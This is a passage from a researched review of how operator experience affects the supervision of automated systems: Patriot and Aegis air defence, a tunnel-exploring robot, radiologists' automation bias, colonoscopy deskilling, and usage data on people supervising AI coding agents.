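Hawley's team then ran a demonstration course based on deliberate practice, in which trainees work repeatedly on difficult cases with expert feedback. The results were positive, and units could then buy the extra training equipment, but the teaching method, which the team considered the most important part, received little follow-up. After a later test, the Pentagon's director of operational testing concluded that Patriot needed more operator expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

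By 2017 Hawley credited the Army with accepting that the system can be wrong, but wrote that it had not substantially lengthened training or kept people in their jobs long enough. He wanted crews to learn through experience when to trust the system, and to build their skill on "tough cases". He also wanted developers to test systems with users early enough to change the design. But he was no longer sure what training would be adequate for this kind of supervision, and he thought it was often unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

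### What Patriot soldiers said in 2019

For *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers about what goes wrong: 15 operators with an average of 2.9 years of Patriot experience, eight trainers with 13.0 years, four evaluators with 10.2 and two others with 6.5. Each soldier sorted cards for eight problems, drawn from earlier studies, by how much damage each problem could do to a mission. The researchers excluded three soldiers from the rankings because of their specialities. A score of 8 means most damaging.

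| Problem | Mean | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete understanding of how the system works | 6.9 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Inability to understand and combine critical information | 5.6 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Insufficient understanding of one's own role in the tactical situation | 5.1 | 6 | 2.1 |
| Attentional tunnelling (fixing on one thing and missing others) | 4.8 | 5 | 2.1 |
| Insufficient mode awareness | 4.3 | 4 | 1.8 |
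| Problems identifying tracks | 3.8 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Automation bias | 3.0 | 2 | 2.2 |
| Double-hatting (managing the system's settings and controlling fire at once) | 2.8 | 2 | 2.0 |

More than half of the soldiers put incomplete understanding first. For example, a soldier might know which setting to change after a given message but not what the change does to the system. The soldiers also named the skill that would help supervision most, and a few named two. Of the 31 answers, eight were about knowing and applying the system, seven about critical or adaptive thinking, six about learning and remembering, and four about thinking faster. Soldiers said they had taught themselves much of what they knew about the system, particularly on deployment, when they had the time and the equipment.

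Automation bias ranked second to last, which is surprising given what happened in 2003. Most soldiers said the Army had stressed its dangers so much that they would not simply defer to the computer. Highly experienced soldiers were less confident and thought operators could still rely on it too much in other ways. The warrant officers who serve as the Army's technical experts on air defence ranked the problem higher than other groups did. Drzymala and colleagues suggested that people may need to understand the system well to see how it could mislead them, but said their groups were too small for meaningful statistical comparison.

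The low ranking is weak evidence that automation bias is rare. The soldiers were giving opinions about which problems matter most, not measuring how crews perform, and a soldier who trusts the computer too much is unlikely to notice doing so. They also could not rank one problem high without ranking others lower. The problems overlap, too. The interviews indicated that operators may accept a wrong classification because they don't know enough to see anything odd about it, so a soldier who ranked poor understanding first may have been ranking a cause of automation bias above the bias itself.

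Drzymala and colleagues proposed seven training measures:

1. Score supervisory skills directly, and not only by whether the crew hit the missile or protected the friendly aircraft.
2. Teach why the system does something, including its limits, as well as which buttons to press.
3. Help trainees build a mental model early on of how the system, the crew and the chain of command fit together.
4. Have crews work through scenarios away from the console, so that they can discuss the "third and fourth order effects" of an action.
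5. Teach established methods of teamwork, which crews otherwise work out by trial and error.
6. Teach which information crews need for situation awareness, where it comes from and how to share it.
7. Train soldiers in one another's roles before deployment, since they will have to double up.

The second and third measures follow most directly from the rankings. The study did not test whether any of the seven would prevent a shootdown. None of them solves the problem of vigilance. Operators typically work 12 to 24 hours at a time in a war zone but seldom do such long watches in training.

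### The Navy's Aegis

The US Navy's Aegis system, like Patriot, can fire at incoming threats without human action. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. It argues that the Army organised itself to favour the machine's decisions and the Navy to favour human ones.

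On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do this by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. The Navy can also automate individual steps, such as sending IFF challenges in a certain area, without automating the decision to fire. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that IFF equipment may well be malfunctioning and advised directing as many air units as possible to a contact that does not reply. But if time was short, the manual told sailors to assume the contact was an enemy, which is close to what the Patriot crew did with the Tornado.

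Choosing the right mode is not enough. Kahn and colleagues note that in some of the Patriot incidents the system was only in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. Favouring human judgement does not always prevent disasters either. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a military aircraft descending. The crew could have spared the airliner if they had trusted the system more.

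The comparison also doesn't show how much the Navy's practice reduces mistakes, because it relies on manuals and a few accidents rather than error rates under similar conditions. On December 22, 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea after its crew mistook the jet for an anti-ship missile, and it narrowly missed a second jet. Both aviators in the first jet ejected and survived. Seck (2025) reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that the Navy's investigation found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

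TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's IFF and data links had been failing intermittently, and that the sailors on watch did not know IFF was down at the time. Investigators still held the captain responsible because the information available to him, taken as a whole, did not justify firing. They also faulted the proficiency of the sailors on watch. The ship was in charge of air defence for a carrier group but had operated with it on only seven of the previous 45 days.

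## A tunnel-exploring robot: when novices and experts step in

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2025) compares how novices and experts supervise a robot exploring tunnels. The robot is much less dangerous than a Patriot system, but Hawley never compared expert and ordinary Patriot crews facing the same false track. The researchers, from Monash University and Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, showed 27 people the same recordings of the robot getting into trouble and recorded when each person stepped in and where they sent it.

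### Four tunnels, one waypoint each

The robot was a simulated tracked vehicle that explored and mapped tunnels by itself. Its software came from CSIRO's entry in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US military research agency's competition in which robots searched underground for objects such as mannequins of survivors. The operator watched the robot's map grow and could see through its cameras. To intervene, she placed a waypoint on the map, which gave the robot a position to drive to and a direction to face.

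Each person supervised four missions. In each one, the robot ran into several delays and then reached a point where the designers had planned for it to fail. In the second tunnel, for example, it hesitated at an intersection, went around a U-turn and finally got stuck at a dead end. The failure in the third tunnel was subtler. Near the end of the mission, the robot chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a shorter one it hadn't.

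People could place only one waypoint per mission, and placing it ended the mission. The researchers later ran the simulation forward from that waypoint to see how much ground the robot would have covered.

Jiang and colleagues sorted people into groups afterwards, based on the experience they reported in a questionnaire. The 11 novices had little or no background in AI or robotics. The 11 intermediates knew some robotics but had never used this simulator. The five people they call experts had used it for one to five years. *Know Thy User*, a study of people controlling several robots at once, used measured skill instead. It rated someone an expert only if they passed a threshold on two of three skills in a calibration task.

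### Early, confident and no better than the robot

Novices stepped in earlier than the other two groups, who waited until the robot was closer to the planned failure. The published sums of squares imply a gap of roughly 70 seconds. Novices mostly responded to obvious cues, such as the robot stopping, sitting near a wall or returning to areas it had already covered.

Almost everyone placed the waypoint near the robot, so much of the difference between experience levels came from the direction in which people pointed the robot. Experienced people pointed it away from the trouble. Novices and intermediates often pointed it towards a detour, and in the first tunnel they sent it into a narrow passage without recognising the difficulty.

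| Group | When they stepped in | Ground covered afterwards | Confidence out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Earliest | No significant difference from the robot alone | 7.0 |
| Intermediate | Closer to the planned failure | More than the robot alone | 4.2 |
| Experienced | Closer to the planned failure | Most | 6.8 |

Some novices set waypoints that left the robot worse off than if they had done nothing. In the third tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. It had no serious trouble there until it took a wrong turn, which only a few people noticed and corrected.

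The confidence ratings come from only 19 people: seven novices, seven intermediates and all five experienced people. Jiang and colleagues suggest that novices overestimated themselves while intermediates knew their limits. This is plausible, but the mission ended when participants placed the waypoint, so none of them saw where it led or found out how well they had done. Experienced people could at least draw on earlier missions, while novices had only their impression that the robot was stuck and that they had done something about it.

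The reported test statistic for confidence (F = 23.29) doesn't match the printed means and standard deviations, which give an F of about 9. The difference between the groups would still be significant, but eight missing answers could change the averages substantially.

### What a stall means to someone who has seen many

Jiang and colleagues think people familiar with the robot wait longer because they know it can get out of some kinds of trouble by itself. One intermediate participant waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot was stuck against a wall because "it sometimes figures out an issue after that amount of time".

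Suppose that 80 of every 100 stalls are temporary and that 72 of those clear within ten seconds. When the robot first stops, the chance that it is permanently stuck is 20%. If it is still there ten seconds later, it is one of the 28 remaining cases, 20 of which are permanent, so the chance has risen to 71%. An operator who knows these rates has good reason to wait, and by waiting she also learns which kind of stall it is. A novice who assumes that a stopped robot is stuck will act at once. An experienced operator judges a stall much as she would an alarm, by how often stalls turn out to be harmless.

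The participants' comments fit this explanation, but the researchers didn't ask them to predict whether the robot would free itself. Such predictions would have tested the mental model directly, as Sheridan and Hennessy recommended. The explanation also doesn't easily account for the intermediates, who had never used this simulator yet waited much longer than the novices did. Perhaps they knew from other robots that navigation software often tries again after a failure, which would be good transfer. If so, knowing when to wait depends less on familiarity with one machine than the explanation suggests.

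*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence that people respond to stalls. Eight people supervised a simulated robot while it learned three object-handling tasks. The researchers estimated how promising each situation was with a score, V, and measured progress as the change in V over a number of steps. Just before people took over, the robot's individual moves were about as good as at other times, but V had stopped rising or had fallen for a while. People's corrections were often poor. The study didn't compare novices with experts, but experience could plausibly change how long a person tolerates a lack of progress.

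Field trials of the same robots show how operators can learn to wait. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) reports on two operators, each with about 100 hours of experience, who each supervised teams of three or four real robots in half-hour searches. They could intervene in six missions, but in the other six they could only watch and confirm the objects the robots found. The teams found 90 of 96 objects with the operators' help and 81 without it. Most of the difference came from one pair of missions, in which a narrow gap held up the unaided robots and they found seven objects instead of 14.

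The operators said that watching the robots work alone had taught them to intervene less. One said, "just leave them be, unless there's a clear-cut reason why you should intervene". They were still learning this even after 100 hours, perhaps because an operator who steps in never finds out whether the robot would have recovered. They recommended showing newcomers what the robots could do alone.

They had also learned from a bad intervention on an earlier cave run, when they took over because they didn't trust the robots, then rolled them over and damaged them. Factors besides knowledge also affect when operators intervene. One operator said he had wanted to intervene more often on a day when he was in a bad mood.

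Jiang and colleagues cite a similar difference in *An Adjustable Autonomy Paradigm For Adapting To Expert-Novice Differences* (Lewis, Tastan and Sukthankar, 2013), where novices gave more stop commands than experts. Participants in that study steered robots by remote control to carry objects together without dropping them. A novice might stop often in this task because she steers badly, even if she judges the situation well.

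### Twenty-seven people, not 108

The tunnel experiment's group differences are less certain than they look. Each of 27 people completed four missions, giving 108 trials. The timing analysis used 96 error degrees of freedom, which is 108 minus the 12 combinations of group and tunnel, so it treated every trial as independent. But a person who is impatient in one tunnel will probably be impatient in the next. A comparison between groups should therefore use 24 error degrees of freedom, which is 27 people minus three groups.

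The correction depends on r, the correlation between trials by the same person:

corrected F = 5.35 / (1 + 3r)

If r is zero, the p-value for the difference in timing rises from 0.006 to 0.012. If r is 0.3, F falls to about 2.8 and p rises to 0.08, which is no longer significant by the usual standard. Jiang and colleagues don't report r. The result for waypoint placement was weaker (p = 0.037), and the correction raises its p-value to about 0.05 even if r is zero.

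The comparison with the robot alone also seems to include only four unaided runs, since the test's degrees of freedom imply that the researchers used one per tunnel. That is too few to show that novices did no better than the robot, although the experiment found no clear benefit from their help.

The rule of one waypoint per mission probably made novices look worse, too. A novice who used her waypoint when the robot hesitated at the intersection had none left when it reached the dead end. On a real mission, she could have helped again. The rule also makes it hard to tell whether novices did badly because they acted too early or because they sent the robot the wrong way. The researchers could separate these two causes by replaying the novices' waypoints at the moments when experienced people stepped in.

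Finally, the study had only five experienced participants, and they knew this simulator. Their good waypoints might reflect what they had learned about one robot's behaviour, and they might do no better than the intermediates with a different robot. Jiang and colleagues included every expert they could find, so a larger study may have to involve other organisations and robots.

### When ten seconds is too long

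Waiting made sense in the tunnels because it took so little time. Suppose an unnecessary waypoint sends the robot on a 30-second detour. The robot has a 72% chance of freeing itself within ten seconds, so waiting saves an average of 0.72 × 30 = 21.6 seconds of detour and takes at most ten.

Now suppose she is watching a driverless vehicle while another vehicle heads straight for it. In the experiment in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), simulated hazards started about 50 metres away and approached at 15 metres per second, so they would reach the vehicle in about 3.3 seconds. An operator who waited ten seconds would be almost seven seconds too late.

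She should act at once even if she knows that the vehicle nearly always avoids a collision. If it does so 99 times in 100, a collision costs $100,000 and an unnecessary stop costs $50, then waiting risks 0.01 × $100,000 = $1,000 on average to save $50. A novice who stops the vehicle because she doesn't understand it would do better here than an expert who waits to see what it does. Someone deciding whether to interrupt an AI coding agent faces the same trade-off, since an unnecessary interruption wastes a few minutes but a deleted database may do much more harm.

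The risk of waiting can also change within a single mission. One operator in the field trials watched a four-legged robot walk into a grassy area while he was barred from intervening. He said he would have moved it away, which might have prevented its fall. The robots couldn't get up after falling, so an experienced operator needs to know which problems are permanent as well as which will pass.

Wang and colleagues asked 18 participants to report which vehicles or drones were approaching, with no time limit, and to rate their own situation awareness. Participants rated their awareness higher with a vest that vibrated to show where the hazards were than with screens alone, and the vest didn't add to their workload. The study didn't test when people should step in or how experience affects that decision. Still, when operators have no time to wait and see, clearer signals like these may help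 more than being patient.

### Letting the robot ask

A robot could also ask for help, as driverless taxis do when they contact a remote worker. In the tunnel experiment, everyone said they would help if the robot asked, except for two people who had no preference. Most also wanted the robot to start the exchange (the reported chi-square value fits 16 or 17 of 27 people).

Jiang and colleagues suggest prompting novices more and interrupting experts less, because novices especially liked being asked and experienced people were more ready to act on their own. But they found no significant effect of expertise on these preferences. Milliken and Hollinger's *Modeling User Expertise for Choosing Levels of Shared Autonomy* offers some support for adapting a robot to its user. Fourteen people drove a simulated robot through obstacles, and increasing the automatic help reduced collisions more for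 low-skilled drivers than for skilled ones. The software estimated their skill from how often they hit things, which is more direct than a questionnaire. Skill would be harder to estimate from when an operator steps in, because an early intervention may reflect either inexperience or real danger.

In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, a follow-up with a real four-legged robot, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) tested two ways for the robot to ask for help. One was a fixed rule that sent an alert when the robot had moved less than four centimetres in 12 seconds or had explored no new ground for ten seconds. The other used software, trained on simulated missions, that estimated how much progress the robot would make alone and how much a person's help was likely to achieve. It sent most of its alerts when the robot was unlikely to make much progress alone, and more of them when help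 looked useful.

Twenty people, mostly novices, each supervised three ten-minute missions while also checking photographs of objects that the robot had found.

| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Trained software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per mission | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to a successful intervention | none | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

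The trained software helped pick out the stalls that deserved attention, as experience seems to do in the tunnels. It sent fewer alerts than the fixed rule, and the robot explored 14% more ground. Participants said alerts helped most when they were busy with the photographs. Their average trust in the robot was slightly higher with the fixed rule, but the difference could easily be chance. The researchers suggest that the fixed rule matched what people already expected trouble to look like.

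The researchers also ran simulated missions with artificial operators modelled on the novices and experts in the tunnel experiment. The robot explored 217 m² with the trained software and novice-like help, but only 199 m² with the fixed rule and expert-like help. In these simulations, asking for help at the right moment made up for less skilled answers. But the artificial operators always responded immediately, and they can't provide new evidence about experts because their behaviour was based on the same small group.

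A robot can only ask for help with problems it can detect. During the field trials, one operator kept the other robots out of a rocky playground once it had been explored well enough. He knew that a four-legged robot could catch a foot in the gaps between the rocks and fall, but the robot's sensors didn't show the ground in enough detail for it to detect the danger before it fell.

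## Doctors checking AI: how far experience protects against wrong advice

Unlike the tunnel robot, which drove itself until somebody stepped in, medical AI mostly gives advice, and a doctor decides every case. A radiologist reading a mammogram (a breast X-ray) sees the AI's suggestion and accepts or rejects it. She doesn't have to judge when to take over or how to work the controls, so her task isolates one part of supervision, noticing that the machine is wrong. Researchers can test this by planting wrong suggestions in cases where they know the true answer and counting how many doctors follow them.

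### Twenty-seven radiologists in 2023

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious it looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave them a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

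| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

Experience only partly protected radiologists against wrong advice, and even the very experienced ones got most cases wrong when they received it. When the advice was right, the three experience groups were almost equally accurate, so a hospital that looked only at those cases could hardly tell which of its radiologists were experienced.

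The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers did not compare these results with reading without AI, so the table can't show how many of the 12 cases the radiologists would have got wrong anyway, or how much the correct advice helped the novices. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI in diagnosis, adds that the readings had no consequences for patients and that real tools make far fewer errors than 12 in 40. Rarer errors might do less harm overall, but each one might be easier to miss.

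Some of the readers' deference was reasonable. If a reader knows only that a system has been right in ten cases out of ten, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that it is right next time at (10 + 1) / (10 + 2), which is about 92%, or odds of 11 to 1. Suppose there are only two possible ratings, and a novice's own reading favours the one the AI didn't suggest by 4 to 1. Combined, the odds still favour the AI's suggestion by 11 to 4, so she should follow it. An expert whose reading favours the other rating by 20 to 1 should overrule the AI.

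In the next 40 cases, the AI was right only 28 times, odds of about 2.3 to 1. At those odds the novice should have overruled it too, but she could not have known them in advance. Experiments like this one count all such cases as automation bias, but part of what they measure is a sensible response to a misleading track record.

### Later studies disagree about the experts

Studies since then mostly agree that wrong advice misleads novices more. They disagree about whether it misleads experts at all.

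Some other studies found, as Dratsch and colleagues did, that experience gives partial protection. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* reports on an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues in which the least experienced radiologists followed wrong advice in 41.7% of cases and the most experienced in 30.0%. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong feedback lowered students' accuracy by 9.6% and qualified radiographers' by 4.3%.

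*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that experience protected readers completely. Nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans, and the AI sometimes marked harmless features. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of the scans with these false marks as unremarkable without AI, but only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both times, but they made 30 readings in each condition, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

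Doctors may not need decades of experience to gain this protection. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, misleading AI output nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage radiology residents on cancer cases. The accuracy of advanced residents, who had completed a rotation in breast imaging, stayed about the same. They were still in training, so a little relevant practice may protect a doctor better than many years of general work.

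The strongest contrary result comes from experienced readers whom the AI misled by failing to mark anything. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a University of Nottingham study, published in July 2026, in which ten readers read mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience, according to *Automation bias in action* by Taib, Partridge and colleagues. The tool missed 14 cancers among the 60 cases in the analysis. The readers caught a median of 71% of these cancers unaided, but only 39% with the AI.

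The same readers did better with AI on healthy breasts that it wrongly marked, correctly clearing 39% of these cases compared with 21% unaided. In one case, the AI's marks had suspicion scores of only 10% and 35%, and two of the ten readers wrongly marked a spot, compared with six without AI. The low scores may have reassured the readers.

Eye tracking also measured complacency directly. On cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. This drop is only about 6%, so less looking may not explain why they missed so many more cancers with the AI. They may have seen something doubtful and dismissed it because the AI had not flagged it.

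Experience seems to protect better against false marks than against missing ones, perhaps because an expert can examine and reject a false mark but has nothing to check when a mark is missing. The Nottingham study had no novice group, though, so it can't show whether beginners would have done even worse.

### Why experience helps

An experienced doctor might form her own judgement before she takes in the AI's advice. She might have stronger evidence of her own to set against it, or she might know what kinds of mistakes the AI tends to make.

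Pesapane's experiment varied whether radiologists read the scan before or after seeing the AI's advice. When they saw the advice first, they followed wrong advice in 36.1% of cases. When they read the scan first, they changed a correct reading to match wrong advice in 33.9%. These rates don't measure quite the same thing, but they suggest that judging first gives little protection. Even when everyone had read the scan first, the least experienced radiologists switched to the wrong advice in 38.3% of cases, compared with 28.3% for the most experienced, AuntMinnieEurope reports. The order of judgement therefore can't be the whole reason why experts do better.

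The evidence better fits the explanation that experienced doctors have stronger independent judgement. Early-stage residents rated only 44% of cancers correctly even when the AI was right, so they had little knowledge to help them reject its advice when it was wrong.

The radiographers who lost less accuracy than students also trusted the AI less, but a doctor who distrusts everything the AI suggests will reject its good advice too. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* tested both whether people followed wrong advice and whether they rejected good advice when diagnosing ear infections. The experienced doctors seem to have been better at telling good advice from bad, and not just more stubborn. The study's measure of automation bias, where a value above 1 means that the AI misled people, fell from 1.4 among medical students to 0.9 among doctors with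 at least 11 years' experience. A similar measure of clinging to a wrong diagnosis despite good advice fell from 1.1 to 0.68.

Self-reported trust is a poor substitute for such tests. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* found that participants, most of them nurses, reported lower trust in the wrong recommendations but still accepted half of them.

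The AI was fictitious both in the study by Dratsch and colleagues and in the ear infection study, so the doctors couldn't have learned its typical errors beforehand. Whatever protected the veterans came from their knowledge of medicine. This leaves a large gap in the evidence, because neither study measured the effect of experience with a particular tool. A radiologist who has used one real tool for five years might learn where it fails, much as the tunnel operators learned which stalls would clear.

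A general course on AI did not prevent wrong advice from harming physicians' reasoning in a trial that Sánchez describes. All 44 physicians had completed the 20-hour course in AI literacy, but those who received deliberately wrong suggestions in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. The course may still have helped somewhat, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison. In another experiment in the same review, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert, so part of the problem may be how people take advice from any source.

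Making the advice easier to check may help more. When the radiologists in Pesapane's study also saw a heatmap of the areas behind the AI's recommendation, they followed wrong advice in 17.8% of cases, about half as often as without it. Sánchez warns that such explanations can be persuasive without accurately showing how the system works, so this benefit may not carry over to other tools.

Doctors do not necessarily do worse with AI overall. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard double reading. Doctors can also do worse by ignoring good advice. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, the language model GPT-4 scored 92% on diagnostic cases by itself, but physicians who could consult it scored 76%, hardly better than the 74% of those who could not.

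### The Polish colonoscopy study

If doctors' own knowledge protects them from wrong AI advice, losing it would make them worse at checking the AI. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey in which 77% of US physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying on AI too much.

The most-discussed evidence concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of her skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma or cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. After that, the doctors did some examinations with the AI and some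 without it, depending on the date.

The researchers compared unaided examinations in the three months before and after the clinics introduced AI, leaving out each clinic's first 100 examinations after the introduction. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

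But this was an observational study, and the clinics' workload also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argued that the extra work could have left doctors hurried or tired. He also doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead.

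An earlier randomised trial had found that this device raised detection by about 20% in relative terms. If the doctors had kept their skill whenever the AI was on and only made less effort when it was off, they should have found adenomas in about 1.2 × 28.4% = 34% of the AI-assisted examinations. They found them in 25.3%. Either the AI was much less useful in these clinics than in the trial, or something else lowered detection whether it was on or off. Busier schedules, different patients or a real loss of skill could each have lowered it.

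The rate fell by 2.9 points among the 14 male doctors, which could be chance, and by 15.1 points among the five women, who started from a much higher rate. Some of the women's fall may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change. A comparison with Polish clinics that had the same change in workload but no AI would have made the cause much clearer.

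### Did later studies find the same loss?

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) recorded how often 13 Norwegian doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
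|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better with AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after the period with AI than before it. For the experienced group, the odds ratio was 0.93, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. This interval is consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%, but not with one as large as the Polish study's odds ratio of 0.69. The AI had not helped the experienced doctors, so they may have relied on it too little to lose any skill.

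Pedersen and colleagues suggest another way to reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss may be a habit that fades once the AI is gone. An earlier eye-tracking study found that doctors' eyes travelled less during colonoscopy when AI was on. A doctor used to waiting for the AI's mark might keep waiting for a while on days without AI.

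A Japanese study doesn't fit this explanation well. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a hospital with AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. However, gains from three years of practice could have hidden a small loss of skill.

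*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, suggests that AI may distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. Doctors working without AI found more large adenomas than doctors using it, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. The study was not randomised, so the patients may also have differed. The detection rate would not reveal this kind of harm because it counts a tiny adenoma the same as a dangerous one.

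In their published reply to letters about the Polish study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their work hypothesis-generating, which seems right. Together, these studies show that doctors' unaided skill can decline quickly, but not that it usually does, and they provide little evidence about doctors who have never worked without AI.

### Which skills are worth keeping

Losing a skill does no harm if nobody needs it any more, but a doctor who checks an AI needs hers for as long as the AI misses things she could have found. Her situation differs from the surgical example in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), which quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade. He once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, surgeons can handle many of those complications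 without opening the abdomen.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter responding to the Polish study, accept that doctors will practise some tasks less and put their attention elsewhere. They want hospitals to schedule regular work or simulation with the AI off, much as airlines give pilots refresher training, and to track performance with and without AI separately.

Tracking individual doctors this way would be slow. A hospital would need about 820 unaided examinations from the same doctor in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. Most of the Norwegian doctors did around 100 per phase, or a few hundred at most. A test using recorded examinations with known answers could be much quicker, because it could leave out most of the patients with nothing to find.

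## AI coding agents: how supervision changes as users gain experience

A programmer using a coding agent hands over the work itself, whereas a doctor using AI usually gets advice and then acts on it herself. The agent reads files, edits code and runs commands for minutes or hours, then reports that it has finished. The programmer can approve each action, let the agent run and interrupt if it goes wrong, or review only the finished result. The software records approvals and interruptions, so its makers can see how supervision changes with experience in far more people than a control-room study could follow.

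### How much an agent can do alone

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can finish. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert and fits a curve to the agent's success rate at different task lengths. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve shows a 50% success rate. It measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent runs.

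According to METR estimates updated on November 20, 2026, and reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold in a year. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) warns against treating equal multiples as equal progress. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

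An agent working at its 50% horizon fails half the time, so somebody still has to check the result. Agents are also weaker where no automatic test can settle whether the work is good. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research group Epoch AI gave six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, some of its own real work. None met its standard for an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

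### What Anthropic's usage data show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analyses how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The basic unit is a turn, which lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn took about 45 seconds.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
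| Sessions in which the agent needed no approval for any action | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |

Anthropic had its own model, Claude, sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, the user had enough help to carry on alone, in another 7% the user wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% the user changed the requirements.

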